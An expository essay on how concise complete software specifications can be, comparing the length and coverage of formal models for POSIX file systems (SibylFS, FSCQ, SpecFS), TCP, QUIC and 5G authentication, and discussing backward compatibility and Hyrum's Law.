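The full test suite has 21,070 scripts, and Ridge and colleagues ran it on more than 40 combinations of operating system, file system and settings. A run takes less than five minutes, including checking every trace against the model. The tests found a storage leak in one file system and a sequence of four calls that sent another, OpenZFS on OS X, into an endless loop.

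The variant for OS X came after those for POSIX and Linux. When Ridge and colleagues first ran the tests on OS X, the POSIX variant rejected thousands of traces, about 5,000 of them for `open`, which has especially many tests because it accepts combinations of flags. They spent four to six weeks working out by hand why the traces failed, and then had to rework the model.

The number of failures is a poor measure of how much text OS X required, because one difference in path resolution can make thousands of tests fail and one changed rule can account for all of them. Ridge and colleagues say it was not obvious at the start that a concise model was possible, rather than a collection of thousands of special cases. In the published results, the model rejects 34 traces from OS X. It rejects nine from the usual Linux configurations, mostly because of the isolated test environment. The behavior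 of these systems is therefore much more regular than the first test run suggested, though Ridge and colleagues don't report how many lines the OS X rules added.

A description shorter than the model's 5,981 lines may exist, so that count is not a lower limit. The tests exercise 98 percent of the model, excluding lines that no test could reach and lines for other platforms. Little of the model is therefore likely to be unused, but the lines that the tests exercise might still be written more briefly.

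### What a complete specification would add

SibylFS covers 25 calls, at most half of the interfaces in the 2016 slides, though some of the missing ones are similar to those it covers. It leaves out asynchronous input and output, signals, special file types such as named pipes, and what happens when the computer crashes. It also leaves out free space, many resource limits, and errors that could occur at any time, such as a disk failure or a lack of memory. The model includes timestamps, but the tests mostly skip them, because POSIX allows a system to update them at intervals, which makes the number of possible states grow too fast to check.

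To fill one of these gaps, a single line could allow every call to return "physical I/O error", but a complete specification must also limit when the error may occur, for example to cases where the disk itself has reported a fault. Otherwise, a file system that always returned this error would satisfy the specification. The specification must also limit when a write may fail for lack of space, but the exact moment at which space runs out depends on the disk layout, which the specification was supposed to leave out. If users accept a margin, one more line would avoid this problem: "a write may fail for lack of space only if the files fill at least 90 percent of the disk".

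Crash behavior can also be short to specify, at least for a file system with simple guarantees, such as FSCQ, which researchers at MIT verified with the Coq proof assistant. Its specification describes each operation by what must be true before it, what is true afterward and what may be true after a crash. As with the $50 transfer, the last part can be a single line: after a crash during the creation of a file, the directory tree is either unchanged or has the new, empty file. FSCQ's specification is short partly because it describes one file system. Ridge and colleagues note that it follows POSIX without covering the variation that POSIX and real systems allow. They also quote its developers' warning that it is easy to write an incomplete specification that fails to exclude some bugs. A crash model for all the systems that SibylFS covers would have to describe what each may lose, and nobody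 has published the length of such a model.

### When one call takes several steps

SibylFS treats every call as taking effect at a single moment between the request and the reply. In *A Concurrent Specification of POSIX File Systems* (2018), Ntzik, da Rocha Pinto and colleagues point out that a call typically makes several separate reads and then one update, and that other programs can act between these steps. They found the standard's account of this to be fragmented and ambiguous.

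Suppose a program tries to open `/a/b/f` when the directory `/a/b` exists but contains no file `f`. The system looks up `a` and then `b`. Before it looks for `f`, another program renames `/a/b` to `/a/old` and creates a file `/a/old/f`. The system then searches the directory it already found, which now contains `f`, so the call succeeds. No file ever existed at `/a/b/f`, so this result is impossible in a model where the call happens all at once.

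A specification that allows other calls to take effect during a path lookup has to describe the lookup one name at a time, much as a program would carry it out. Specifications can usually leave out such a procedure, but here it is part of the required behavior because other programs can observe its steps. Requiring every call to take effect in a single step would keep the specification short, but it would force file systems to use careful locking and rule out existing ones that lock less strictly. The SibylFS tests can't show how often this matters because they run one call at a time.

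Ntzik and colleagues apply their specification to lock files. A program claims a shared resource by creating a file with an agreed name, and deletes the file when finished. If the file already exists, another program is using the resource. This works only if no other program deletes the file in the meantime, which a file system can't guarantee because its names are public. The specification of a lock file therefore has to include an assumption about what all other programs do. The accompanying technical report has 54 pages, but these include explanation and proofs, so its length can't be compared with SibylFS's line count.

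### Why a short model can also be a specification

In 1984, Carroll Morgan and Bernard Sufrin published a 15-page article specifying the Unix filing system in Z, a notation based on set theory. According to Ridge and colleagues, such earlier models don't try to cover the full complexity of POSIX. They usually ignore symbolic links, permissions and timestamps, and don't cover concurrent programs.

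A very short model could look like this:

```
files:            a map from paths to contents
read(p)           returns files[p]
write(p, text)    sets files[p] to text
delete(p)         removes p from files
```

A short model of a POSIX file system can be precise and, for many purposes, accurate. Ridge and colleagues found that most of the systems they tested behaved very similarly when they considered only successful calls by a single program and left out symbolic links, trailing slashes and permissions. A short model can describe this shared behavior, but much of their specification, SibylFS, deals with the cases outside it.

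Whether the short model is complete depends on which file systems people would reject. The model doesn't represent users, so a file system that lets every user read every other user's files satisfies it. The owner of a device that runs a single program might accept such a file system, but a university with a shared server would reject it.

Researchers also build small models for narrow purposes. FiSC, a tool that found serious errors in file systems, mostly in crash handling, records little more than each file's name, size and number of links. COMMUTER, a tool for studying how well software uses many processors, has a model in which file names have no structure and can only be compared for equality. These models are adequate for their tasks, but nobody could use them to decide whether a file system is acceptable.

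The choice of interface also affects the specification's length. BilbyFs is a verified file system that runs inside the Linux kernel. Amani and Murray describe a correctness specification for it with 16 operations. The kernel requests these operations from a file system after it has dealt with the program's call. One of them looks up a single name in a directory, so the specification doesn't need the rules for whole paths. Those rules still affect what users see, but they belong to the specification of another part of the kernel.

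### SysSpec and its generated file system

In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification and had language models generate a file system from it, rather than verifying existing code. Their framework, SysSpec, divides the system into modules and describes each in three parts. The first gives the conditions before and after each function runs, sometimes with an algorithm. The second lists what the module needs from other modules and offers to them, and the third gives the rules for locking. The text is structured English with some type declarations, which Liu and colleagues call "not strictly formal". A second language model reviews the generated code against the specification, and ordinary tests follow, but the code is not proved correct.

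The result, SpecFS, has 45 modules and follows the design of AtomFS, an earlier verified file system. It fails 64 of 754 tests in a standard suite, and Liu and colleagues attribute all 64 failures to functions that SpecFS doesn't implement. The generated C code has about 4,300 lines. In their conference slides, they give a similar figure that includes ten features added later. SJTU-IPADS's *Artifact Evaluation for SpecFS*, which accompanies the published code, states that the code connecting SpecFS to Linux was supplied in advance, not written by the models.

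Liu and colleagues compared specification and code for six layers of the original system and for the ten features, and the specification had fewer lines in every case. They présent the comparison as a bar chart without totals, and a line of English can hold more than a line of C, so the result is some evidence that the specifications are shorter but does not give a reliable ratio.

The specifications also contain a lot that no user requires. Liu and colleagues print one, from a test separate from SpecFS, for a Linux kernel function that finds a directory entry by name. The required result takes a few lines: return the matching entry and add one to its count of users, or return nothing if there is no match. The specification then lists the comparisons in the order the program should make them, followed by the rules for two kinds of lock. It is more than twice as long as the finished function,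 which has about 35 lines of C.

The language models needed much of this extra text. Given only the functional descriptions, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly wrote at most 40 percent of the 40 modules that don't use locking, mainly because the modules' interfaces didn't match. It wrote all 40 correctly when it also had the interface descriptions. Of the five modules that use locking, it got none right without the locking rules, four with them, and all five after it was shown its mistakes and tried again. But an AI can need a longer text to write a program than a person needs to judge that program. A proof that the functions do what their descriptions require would let a reviewer skip the algorithms, and also the locking rules if every call had to take effect atomically.

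Other parts would have to stay. For instance, the specification fixes the size of a file after a write as the larger of its old size and the end of the new data:

```
new size = max(old size, offset + length)
```

If a program writes 50 bytes at position 80 of a 100-byte file, the new size is 130 bytes. The new size is the larger of the old size and the sum of the write position and the number of bytes written. Any implementation of the file system has to contain this formula or something equivalent.

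Liu and colleagues report that they usually found a fault first in the generated C code, then checked the design against the specification and found most of the problems there. Running the program exposed errors and omissions that someone who only read the specification would have had to notice by reading. Four students also implemented the extent feature and the `rename` module, both from specifications and by writing the code by hand. Working from specifications was 3 times as fast for the extent feature and 5.4 times as fast for `rename`. This measures how quickly people can write a specification, and reviewing one may take more or less time.

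SpecFS keeps its files in memory and has no crash guarantees, so its 4,300 lines describe a much simpler system than an ordinary disk file system. That count also can't be compared with SibylFS's 5,981 lines, because SibylFS covers four platforms and many permitted behaviors, while SpecFS is one program in a different language.

### Ten features and 3,157 changes to ext4

The ten added features come from ext4, a widely used Linux file system, and its predecessors. Most are invisible to programs, apart from their effect on speed and space. An extent, for example, records a run of neighboring disk blocks as one item instead of listing every block. Delayed allocation holds data in memory before assigning it disk blocks, which eliminated 99.9 percent of the data writes in one test. Of the ten, only finer timestamps clearly change what ordinary calls return. Checksums, encryption and logging matter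 when a disk fails, somebody steals it or the power goes out.

Each feature in SysSpec needed new specification text because SysSpec's specification describes the design. A specification of required behavior could stay the same when extents are added, but it might need to change for delayed allocation, because a crash can then destroy more data.

Liu and colleagues also classified all 3,157 changes to ext4 from Linux 2.6.19 to 6.15. Bug fixes and maintenance made up 82.4 percent of the changes. New features made up only 5.1 percent, but accounted for 18.4 percent of the changed lines. About 80 percent of the bug fixes involved fewer than 20 lines. Most of the bugs were semantic, meaning that the code did the wrong thing rather than misusing memory or locks.

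The fast commit feature shows how much code can serve a simple requirement. Once a program's call to `fsync` succeeds, the program's data must survive a crash. Fast commit makes the call faster by writing a smaller record to the log, but does not change this requirement. The first nine changes for the feature added more than 4,000 lines, more than the four main modules of SibylFS combined. Another 55 changes fixed bugs in fast commit.

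A specification can therefore be far shorter than ext4. But fast commit is an optimization that a clean implementation would leave out, so this comparison doesn't refute the contrary claim. Bug fixes don't show that a specification must be long either, since most of them presumably make the code do what people wanted in the first place.

### Turning the model into a file system

SibylFS offers a better comparison with a clean implementation because it can run. If a program picks one of the permitted results at each step, the model behaves like a file system. Ridge and colleagues mounted earlier versions on Linux this way, as prototypes. The model keeps its data in two maps, one for files and one for directories. *Towards verified file systems* (Giugliano, 2018) explains how replacing these maps with a storage layer that reads and writes a disk would turn the specification into an implementation.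 For this purpose, Giugliano specified a B-tree, a search structure suited to disks, and proved its find and insert operations correct.

A clean file system for one platform could thus consist of roughly the same rules as the model's variant for that platform, plus a storage layer. The rules for paths, permissions and errors would appear in both the specification and the program, so a reviewer who read the specification instead of the program would skip only the storage layer. If that layer were as long as the rules, the specification would be half as long as the program. For the specification to be a quarter as long as the program, the storage layer would have to be three times as long as the rules.

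This estimate assumes that nobody will find a much shorter way to write the rules. That is plausible after two years of work on a concise model, but not proven. The estimate also assumes that people want the existing rules. A new file system that treated every trailing slash on a file's path as an error and had no symbolic links would have a shorter specification and a shorter program.

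## Network protocols: TCP, QUIC and 5G authentication

A file system mainly has to work with programs on its own computer. Network software also has to work with programs on other computers, which other people wrote and nobody can update all at once. Its specification therefore has to cover the messages it exchanges with other machines, even though users never see them. Researchers have specified TCP in almost full detail. For QUIC, a newer protocol, they have mainly specified which packets a machine may send, and for 5G authentication, which data must stay secret and what the parties must agree on.

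### TCP in 386 pages

Internet standards are mostly English documents called RFCs. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a contradiction in the 1981 TCP standard about how a machine that has requested a connection should reply when it then receives a request from the other side. In a diagram, the machine sends only an acknowledgment. In an example nine pages later, it sends an acknowledgment and a request of its own. A 1989 correction confirmed the example, which programmers were already following.

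In the Netsem project, Bishop and colleagues wrote a formal specification of TCP, a simpler protocol called UDP, and the Sockets API, the set of calls through which programs use both. The specification describes a single machine, covering the calls that programs make, the messages that enter and leave the machine, and the passage of time. The team wrote a first draft from the RFCs and existing source code, then recorded several thousand traces from FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP. Whenever the specification rejected a trace, they had to decide whether to correct the specification or report a bug in the system.

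The specification fills 386 typeset pages. About 8,600 of its 25,800 lines are logic, and the rest are comments. The TCP/IP code in BSD, the Unix family that includes FreeBSD, has 15,000 to 20,000 lines of C, which is 1.7 to 2.3 times the lines of logic.

A clean implementation would probably have a lower ratio. The BSD code is optimized and multithreaded, with special paths for common cases and much code left over from earlier versions. If a clean version needed half as many lines, it would be about as long as the specification. The C line count may also include comments, or parts of the lower-level protocol IP that the specification leaves out. On the other hand, the specification describes differences among three operating systems, while the C code is one program. But a reviewer who needed the specification's comments to follow the logic would have to read more lines than the C program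 contains.

Bishop and colleagues write that the specification's size seems inescapable. They doubt that TCP has a simple "Platonic essence" in any useful sense, and they were not trying to distill one. TCP sets up and closes connections, keeps a fast sender from overwhelming a slow receiver, slows down when the network is congested, estimates how long messages take, and resists certain attacks. These functions affect one another and are not clearly divided into modules.

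Each function also matters in some circumstances. For example, TCP numbers the bytes it sends using 32 bits, so the numbering restarts after about 4.3 billion bytes. That takes almost an hour at 10 megabits per second, but only 3.4 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, when the receiver could mistake a delayed message from the previous round for a current one. TCP has a separate mechanism to prevent this, which a specification might be able to omit for a slow link but not for a data center.

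The word "inescapable" applies to the task Bishop and colleagues chose, describing how existing TCP systems actually behave. A complete specification for one new program could permit less behavior, for instance by prescribing a single method of congestion control and one choice wherever existing systems differ. But this simplifies only what the program sends. It must still respond sensibly to everything other machines may send, including messages from old or faulty software and from attackers.

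### Specifying the connection instead of the machine

Bishop and colleagues also wrote a more abstract specification of the service that two machines running TCP provide together. Suppose a program sends the word "hello" to a program on another computer. The detailed specification covers each message that carries part of the word, with its byte numbers, its acknowledgment and any retransmission after a loss. The service specification can treat the connection as roughly two streams of data, one in each direction. The five characters enter one stream and later come out the other end in the same order.

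This makes network behavior much simpler to describe, although some details of opening and closing connections remain. The Sockets API stays about as complex. The service specification has to include which errors a call may return, what happens when the other side closes the connection, and whether a call waits for data, because all of this is visible to programs.

Bishop and colleagues related the two specifications with a function that computes the state of the service from the detailed states of both machines and the messages in transit. They used recorded traces to test whether each detailed step matched a permitted step of the service. They did not try to prove this for all cases because the size of the specifications made a proof daunting.

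The service specification resembles the main specification of IronRSL, which leaves out how several machines reach agreement. But one team wrote the software for all of IronRSL's machines, whereas a TCP program has to work with machines that run other people's software. The service specification alone can't ensure this. Two computers using a private protocol could provide the same streams, but neither could load an ordinary web page. A program that ignored congestion could also deliver its data correctly while slowing down everyone else's. The service specification would be enough only for someone who controlled both ends and didn't care how their traffic affected other people's.

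### QUIC packets and a monitor that judges them

QUIC is a transport protocol that Google introduced to replace the combination of TCP and TLS, the usual encryption protocol. It is the basis of HTTP/3, the current version of the web's main protocol. McMillan and Zuck (2019), in *Formal specification and testing of QUIC*, specified it as a monitor, an abstract machine that watches the packets on the network. Before each packet, the monitor checks whether the rules allow it, and then updates its record of what has happened. One simplified rule prevents a machine from using the same packet number twice:

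```
before machine s sends a packet with number n:
    require  not used(s, n)
    used(s, n) := true
```

Packets contain smaller units called frames, and most of the specification consists of rules for 20 types of frame. A stream frame carries a piece of an application's data, together with the position where the piece starts (its offset) and its length. A mark called `fin` shows that the stream ends there. Partly in words, the rule for a stream frame *f* is:

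```
end = f.offset + f.length

require  sender and receiver share a connection and the sender has its keys
require  end ≤ amount of data the application has written
require  f.data = the application's data from f.offset to end
require  f.fin  if and only if  the application has closed the stream
                                and end = amount of data written
require  end ≤ limit set by the receiver
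require  the receiver allows this stream
```

Suppose an application has written 1,000 bytes and the receiver currently accepts only the first 800. A frame with offset 500 and length 200 is legal if it contains the right bytes, but one with offset 700 and the same length is illegal because it ends at 900, past the receiver's limit. The sender may also split the first frame's 200 bytes between two frames or send that frame again. The rule doesn't specify how to divide the data, when to send each piece or what to repeat, so a QUIC program has to decide these things itself.

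McMillan and Zuck generated tests from the same text. At each step, a solver picks a random packet that satisfies the rules, and the tester, acting as a client, sends it to a real server. The monitor then checks the server's replies.

They tested four servers, one of them only briefly, and found 27 errors. Thirteen were violations of the specification, 12 were crashes, and in two cases the server stopped making progress. They identified the causes of 23 errors, 18 of which appeared only after unusual or hostile sequences of packets.

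The stream-frame rule, which is only a few lines long and doesn't mention memory, exposed one of the most serious errors. A server sent a frame that was longer than intended, and the extra bytes came from unrelated parts of its memory. The monitor rejected the frame because the bytes differed from those the server had already sent for the same positions. This happened only about once in 20,000 events.

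### What the QUIC specification leaves out

All the rules above restrict packets that a machine sends, so a server that never sends anything satisfies them. McMillan and Zuck covered only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite trace. They left out liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, so their specification permits a machine to resend lost data but never requires it to.

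McMillan and Zuck also left out timing, and with it the whole standard for detecting losses and controlling congestion. Their specification has no rules for how a machine should respond to illegal packets, and it omits several features, such as negotiating the protocol version. For the security handshake, the tester used an existing TLS program instead of a specification. We therefore can't tell from this specification's length how long a complete one would be, and McMillan and Zuck don't give a total line count.

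One of the errors shows why progress matters. When a client's network address changes, for example because a phone leaves a Wi-Fi network, the server has to check that the client is at the new address. One server waited for a timer before starting this check, and each further change restarted the timer. A client that kept switching between two addresses never received any more data. The server had broken no rules about packets, and the testers noticed the error only because it had stopped sending data. The finding led them to an attack on the protocol itself, in which an outsider copies a client's packets and sends them from another address. A later draft of the standard included defenses against it.

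McMillan and Zuck found that a large part of the QUIC standard, perhaps most of it, could not usefully be tested from outside. The standard mostly describes what a program should do internally, while an observer sees only packets. For example, a client must start using an identifier chosen by the server once it has received the server's first packet, but an observer can't tell when the client processed that packet. The formal rule therefore applies only to packets that the client could not have sent without processing the server's packet, such as one that acknowledges it. The standard also requires a certain initial value to be unpredictable, which no test can establish.

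This is a limit on testing, and a specification for a proof would face it less often, because a proof deals with the program's code and can refer to the moment when the client processes a packet. Such requirements would make the specification longer and more like the program, because they refer to its internal events. A reviewer can't dismiss them all as advice to programmers, since the security of the connection depends on some of them, including the one about unpredictability.

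### How testing both sides exposes a loose rule

Testing the TCP specification against traces from real systems could show that it was too strict, because it would reject some of them. This method was less suited to detecting rules that were too loose, since a rule that permits too much accepts every real trace.

McMillan and Zuck could detect some loose rules because they also used the specification to generate packets. If they had forgotten the line about the receiver's limit, the tester, acting as a server, would sometimes send 900 bytes to a client that accepts 800. A correct client would report a protocol error, although the specification permitted the packet. McMillan and Zuck would then investigate and find the missing line. More generally, if a client and a server together can ever violate the specification, at least one of them must fail some test on its own.

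The formal methods company Galois repeated the experiment on Picoquic, a QUIC implementation written for research. Galois reports in *QUIC Testing, a Quick Replication* that a failed test can mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is too strict or that it is too loose. Deciding which requires close knowledge of both the specification and the standard.

The method also finds a loose rule only if some real program rejects what the rule permits. Galois noticed that the specification lacked a rule against acknowledging a packet that contains only an acknowledgment. Two machines that did this could keep acknowledging each other indefinitely, but a receiver has no obvious reason to reject a single superfluous acknowledgment. Galois added the rule from the standard, and the tests then showed that Picoquic violated it. A person had to find this gap by comparing the specification with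 the standard, as a reviewer would.

### Error codes, ambiguity and time

In 2021, a group at the Belgian university UCLouvain updated the specification to a later draft of the standard and extended it. Crochet, Rousseaux and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy*, divided 265 requirements into five groups:

| Status of requirement | Number |
|---|---:|
| Covered by McMillan and Zuck, now updated | 41 |
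| Newly covered in full | 41 |
| Newly covered in part | 21 |
| Left for future work | 81 |
| Impossible to verify with this method | 81 |

Even after the extension, the specification covered fewer than two fifths of the requirements. Much of the new work concerned error codes, which a program has to send when it receives certain illegal packets. To test each code, Crochet and colleagues altered the specification to break a particular rule, then checked the reply. Each of the 16 error tests for servers needed its own file. As with the error codes of POSIX, the text grows with the number of mistakes a program has to recognize.

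The group ran each test 100 times on seven servers and seven clients. Every server failed all 100 runs of at least one test. The programs ranged from 18,000 to 129,000 lines. The length of an existing QUIC program is a poor guide to the length of a clean and correct one, because the short programs may be missing required behavior and the long ones may contain a lot that the standard doesn't require.

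To formalize the standard, the group also had to settle questions that the English text left open. After a client moves to a new address, the server should reply to the address that sent the highest-numbered packet of a certain kind. But QUIC numbers handshake packets and application-data packets separately, and the rule doesn't specify which numbers to compare. Picoquic failed under one reading and passed under the other. Clarifying the rule would add almost no length to the specification, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first.

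Timing was harder to add because the tester spends time computing each packet, and a program being tested could react to that delay as if the network were slow. Rousseaux, Crochet and colleagues (2025), in *Network Simulator-centric Compositional Testing*, solved this by running the tester and the program inside a simulator whose artificial clock doesn't advance while the tester is computing. They could then state time limits directly. In a small example protocol, the rule records the time of each "ping" and requires a "pong" within three seconds. A deadline also turns "the reply eventually comes" into a safety property, because an observer can see that the time has passed without a reply.

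With this method, Rousseaux and colleagues covered the standard for loss detection and congestion control, except for one feature that the simulator didn't support. The 2019 specification had left out all 37 of the standard's mandatory requirements and all 27 of its recommendations. The tests also showed that Picoquic closed some connections too early, after a certain number of retransmissions instead of after the required idle time, and its code now contains a correction. So a complete specification can state time limits, but a protocol with dozens of timing rules needs dozens of additions.

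### Short goals for 5G authentication

When a phone joins a 5G network, the phone and the subscriber's mobile company have to confirm each other's identity and establish a fresh key. The phone may be abroad and using another company's antennas, so the protocol involves three parties: the phone, the serving network that runs the antennas, and the home network that has the subscriber's contract. The main protocol, 5G AKA, works roughly like this:

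1. The phone sends its permanent identity to the home network in encrypted form, by way of the serving network.
2. The home network creates a random challenge. It adds a counter and a code that only someone with the SIM card's secret key could compute. The serving network receives the challenge and a session key, and passes the challenge on to the phone.
3. The phone checks the code and confirms that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. It then computes the same session key and sends a response.
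4. The serving network checks the response and forwards it. The home network confirms it and tells the serving network who the subscriber is.

If the counters of the phone and the home network have drifted apart, another exchange brings them back together.

*A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) is based on four documents, totaling 722 pages, by 3GPP, which develops mobile phone standards. The paper models the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. The analysis covers any number of phones and networks. It assumes that an attacker can read, change and invent radio messages but can't break the cryptography.

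The security goals are separate from the model, and each takes about a line. In slightly simplified notation, these formulas express secrecy and a basic form of agreement:

```
secrecy:    for all a, t, i:   Claim_secret(a, t) at time i
                               implies  the attacker never knows t

agreement:  for all m, i:      Received(m) at time i
                               implies  Sent(m) at some earlier time j
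```

The second formula means that an attacker can't make anyone accept an invented message. The goals for 5G also require the two parties to agree on who is communicating with whom. A stronger form of this goal requires each completed run on one side to match a separate run on the other, so an attacker can't replay an old session.

The protocol model has about 500 lines. Another 1,000 lines contain 124 statements for Tamarin to prove or refute, and a further 1,000 lines of Python guide its search. A reviewer could skip the Python and many of the statements, because some only help Tamarin and others repeat a goal with one assumption removed to show that the assumption is necessary.

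A reviewer still has to read the model. `Claim_secret`, `Sent` and `Received` are labels the researchers attached to particular steps of the protocol. If they had attached a label to the wrong step, Tamarin might have proved a formula that didn't mean what they intended. The specification a person has to trust therefore consists of a few short goals and about 500 lines that give them their meaning.

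Comparing those 500 lines with the 722 pages would be misleading, because the documents cover a second authentication method and later changes of keys, which the model leaves out. The model also omits message lengths and most fixed values in messages, and it treats the cryptographic functions as perfect. A phone that followed the model but arranged the bits differently from the documents couldn't connect to any network. Basin and colleagues analyzed the protocol's design and didn't prove anything about the software in phones.

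### What the 5G analyses found

The standard omitted some of the most important goals. It did not require the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, although establishing that key is the main purpose of the protocol. It also did not clearly require the phone to wait for proof that the serving network had the same key. Basin and colleagues had to supply the missing goals from their own understanding of what such a protocol is for.

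One flaw could have led a network to charge calls to the wrong customer. The serving network receives the session key in step 2 and the subscriber's identity in step 4. If two sessions run at once, it might combine the key from one with the identity from the other. An earlier draft sent the key and identity together, but a revision in March 2018 separated them. The researchers proposed a small repair that adds the encrypted identity from step 1 to the last message, so that the serving network can match the key to the right identity.

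Another flaw lets an attacker recognize a phone. The attacker records a challenge and later sends it to phones nearby. The phone that originally received it finds the code genuine but the counter too old, and reports that the counters are out of step. Any other phone reports that the code is wrong. The attacker can therefore tell whether a particular person is present, without learning the person's name. The standard specified this kind of privacy only against attackers who listen without transmitting. Basin and colleagues report in their 2025 retrospective that later versions of the standard fixed all the flaws they had found except this one.

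The researchers had treated each network as a single party to keep the model manageable, although the standard divides it into several components. *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA* (2019) instead modeled all the parties that the protocol's specification defines, and showed that the protocol's security depends critically on unstated assumptions about the channels between them. Merging components shortens a model, but it also removes the messages between them and any faults in those messages.

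According to the retrospective, understanding the standard took several months of the 2018 analysis, and writing the model afterwards took relatively little time. Language models might speed up the reading. *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecGPT, which splits the documents into meaningful passages, uses language models to extract the protocol's states and transitions, and combines several outputs to make the result more reliable.

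A person would still need to compare an extracted model with the documents, which have their own gaps and contradictions. The retrospective recommends research on translating documents into models but warns that language models could introduce further errors by inventing details. Extraction also can't recover a goal that is missing from the documents, such as agreement on the session key.

### Which faulty programs each specification would accept

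Suppose an AI writes a phone's network software, and the reviewer reads only a specification. A phone that never connects to anything would satisfy the secrecy and agreement goals, because it reveals no secrets and accepts no false messages. It would also satisfy the QUIC rules of 2019, as would a phone that floods the network by repeating a single legal frame forever. The Netsem specification is much harder to satisfy with a useless program, because it covers calls, messages, timing and congestion control together. It is also far longer than the other two, as far as their published sizes can be compared.

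In their retrospective, Basin and colleagues argue that the size of protocols is no obstacle to specifying them, because a formal specification need not include every detail. For example, the experts who specified QUIC kept up with its changing drafts. But the argument is about specifications for testing and for proofs about simple models. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that this approach gives up the goal of certain correctness, and that complete verification is practically impossible because people rarely write down everything they expect of a protocol. The short specifications were useful because they exposed serious errors, but they don't show that a short specification could replace reading the code.

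Some of the required behavior comes from choices that designers could have made differently. The retrospective describes SIP, a protocol for setting up Internet calls. By 2009, its description ran to 142 documents and tens of thousands of pages. Two early extensions added five new message types to do much the same job as an existing exchange of messages, when a yes-or-no flag on the existing messages would have been enough. Even a simplified model of one extension has 11 states and 15 transitions.

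TCP's designers could also have made it easier to check. A machine makes some internal choices that affect its messages only many steps later, so the Netsem checker had to track many possibilities. For TCP, it also needed debugging records from inside FreeBSD. Bishop and colleagues suggest that new protocols should expose such choices so that an ordinary function can check each step.

The counters in 5G have a similar history. They date from the 3G standard, when SIM cards could not generate good random numbers and needed another way to recognize old challenges. 5G SIM cards can generate good random numbers, so Basin and colleagues suggest replacing the counters with a more standard method, which would also remove the need to keep them synchronized.

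## Backward compatibility and accumulated behavior

The counters in 5G once solved a real problem, but some required behavior began as an accident. A program does something its developers never intended, people build things that depend on that behavior, and nobody can remove it without breaking what they built.

Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the error to an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, where it made leap years easier to handle. Excel copied the error so that people could move worksheets between the two programs. Excel stores dates as day numbers, with January 1, 1900 as day 1. February 28 is day 59, the nonexistent February 29 is day 60, and every later date's number is one too high. The error gives wrong weekdays only for the first two months of 1900, but correcting it would shift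 almost every date in existing worksheets by a day.

This accident takes very little text:

```
leap(y) = (4 divides y and (100 does not divide y or 400 divides y))
          or y = 1900
```

Both the specification and the program need the last line. Accidents add much more text when no short rule describes them.

### Hyrum's Law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, noticed that even trivial changes to a widely used library could break distant systems. This led to Hyrum's Law: once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not it is guaranteed in the documentation. These include behaviors that are rarely documented, such as speed.

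Suppose a company's library sorts customers by surname, with no rule for ordering those who share one. Another department then writes a program that sends a letter to the first Smith on the list and relies on that being the same Smith every time. A replacement for the library now has to put the Smiths in the old order. Some sorting algorithms rearrange equal elements in a way that may have no simpler description than the algorithm itself. The specification would then have to contain the algorithm, which it could previously leave out.

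Users can even depend on behavior they don't know about. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 24H2 triggers a 20-year-old bug in GTA San Andreas* reports that a seaplane vanished from the game after a Windows update. The game's configuration file lacked a few numbers for the plane, so the game used whatever values earlier code had left in memory, and for two decades those values happened to work. The update changed critical sections, which are locks that keep two threads from running the same code at once, and the new version left different values in memory.

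Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer, defended the change in the comments on his post *Why is Windows still tinkering with critical sections?* (2025). He argued that if the contents of leftover memory were part of the contract, Microsoft could never change any code or even upgrade its compiler. The game's developers had also fixed the bug in a later version, so it affected only people who chose to run an old one.

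Hyrum's Law covers any behavior that somebody depends on, while a complete specification has to exclude only what the people responsible would reject. Microsoft rejects a version of Excel that moves every date by a day, but it accepted the loss of the seaplane. So the law doesn't imply that all of an old program's behavior is required, and somebody has to decide which users matter.

### Two kinds of de facto standard

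Sets make it easier to compare the two kinds of de facto standard that Bishop and colleagues distinguish: what existing implementations do and what existing applications assume. If B1, B2 and B3 are the sets of behaviors that three implementations show, and A1 to An are the sets of behaviors with which each of n applications works, then:

```
a new application must cope with everything in    B1 ∪ B2 ∪ B3
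a replacement must stay within                    A1 ∩ A2 ∩ ... ∩ An
```

If the three implementations are file systems that list files in different orders, a new photo viewer should work with all three orders. But a replacement file system has to list files alphabetically if one existing viewer depends on that order, even if two of the three existing file systems don't use it.

Each additional application can narrow the set of behaviors allowed in a replacement but cannot widen it. As applications accumulate, M, the length of the shortest acceptable program, therefore never falls, and neither does the lower limit on the length of a complete specification.

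Additional implementations widen the range of behavior a specification must allow, which often makes the specification longer. The TCP specification by Bishop and colleagues has more than 260 places where FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP differ. They handled some of the differences by making the specification depend on the operating system, much as SibylFS has variants for different platforms. They think designers could avoid most such variation by specifying a protocol before anyone implements it.

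Finding out what applications assume is harder, because the assumptions are spread across programs that the developers of a replacement may never have seen. Bishop and colleagues suggest running applications on top of a program that can show any behavior the specification permits, instead of the narrower range that one real system shows. An application that fails this test makes an assumption the specification doesn't support.

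### How browsers repair malformed pages

For years, the written standard for HTML, the language of web pages, differed from what browsers did. Versions 2 to 4 were based on SGML, an older standard for markup languages. The *Introduction* to a book on HTML parsing gives the example of `<input checkbox>`. Under SGML's rules, this is short for `<input type="checkbox">`, but browsers read it as an input field with an empty attribute named `checkbox`. Most web pages also contained errors, and SGML had no rules for handling them.

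In 2006, the standard's editor, Ian Hickson, wrote down how a parser should treat every page, correct or not. Hickson (2013) recalled that the main challenge was that no browsers agreed, so the first step was to work out what existing pages needed. The first draft was closer to Internet Explorer than other browsers were. *HTML5 Parsing spec first draft ready* (Hickson, 2006) lists deliberate differences from Internet Explorer, one of which Hickson planned to check against data from real pages. Of the two kinds of de facto standard, he was looking for the assumptions built into existing pages, and the browsers' behavior was evidence of what those might be.

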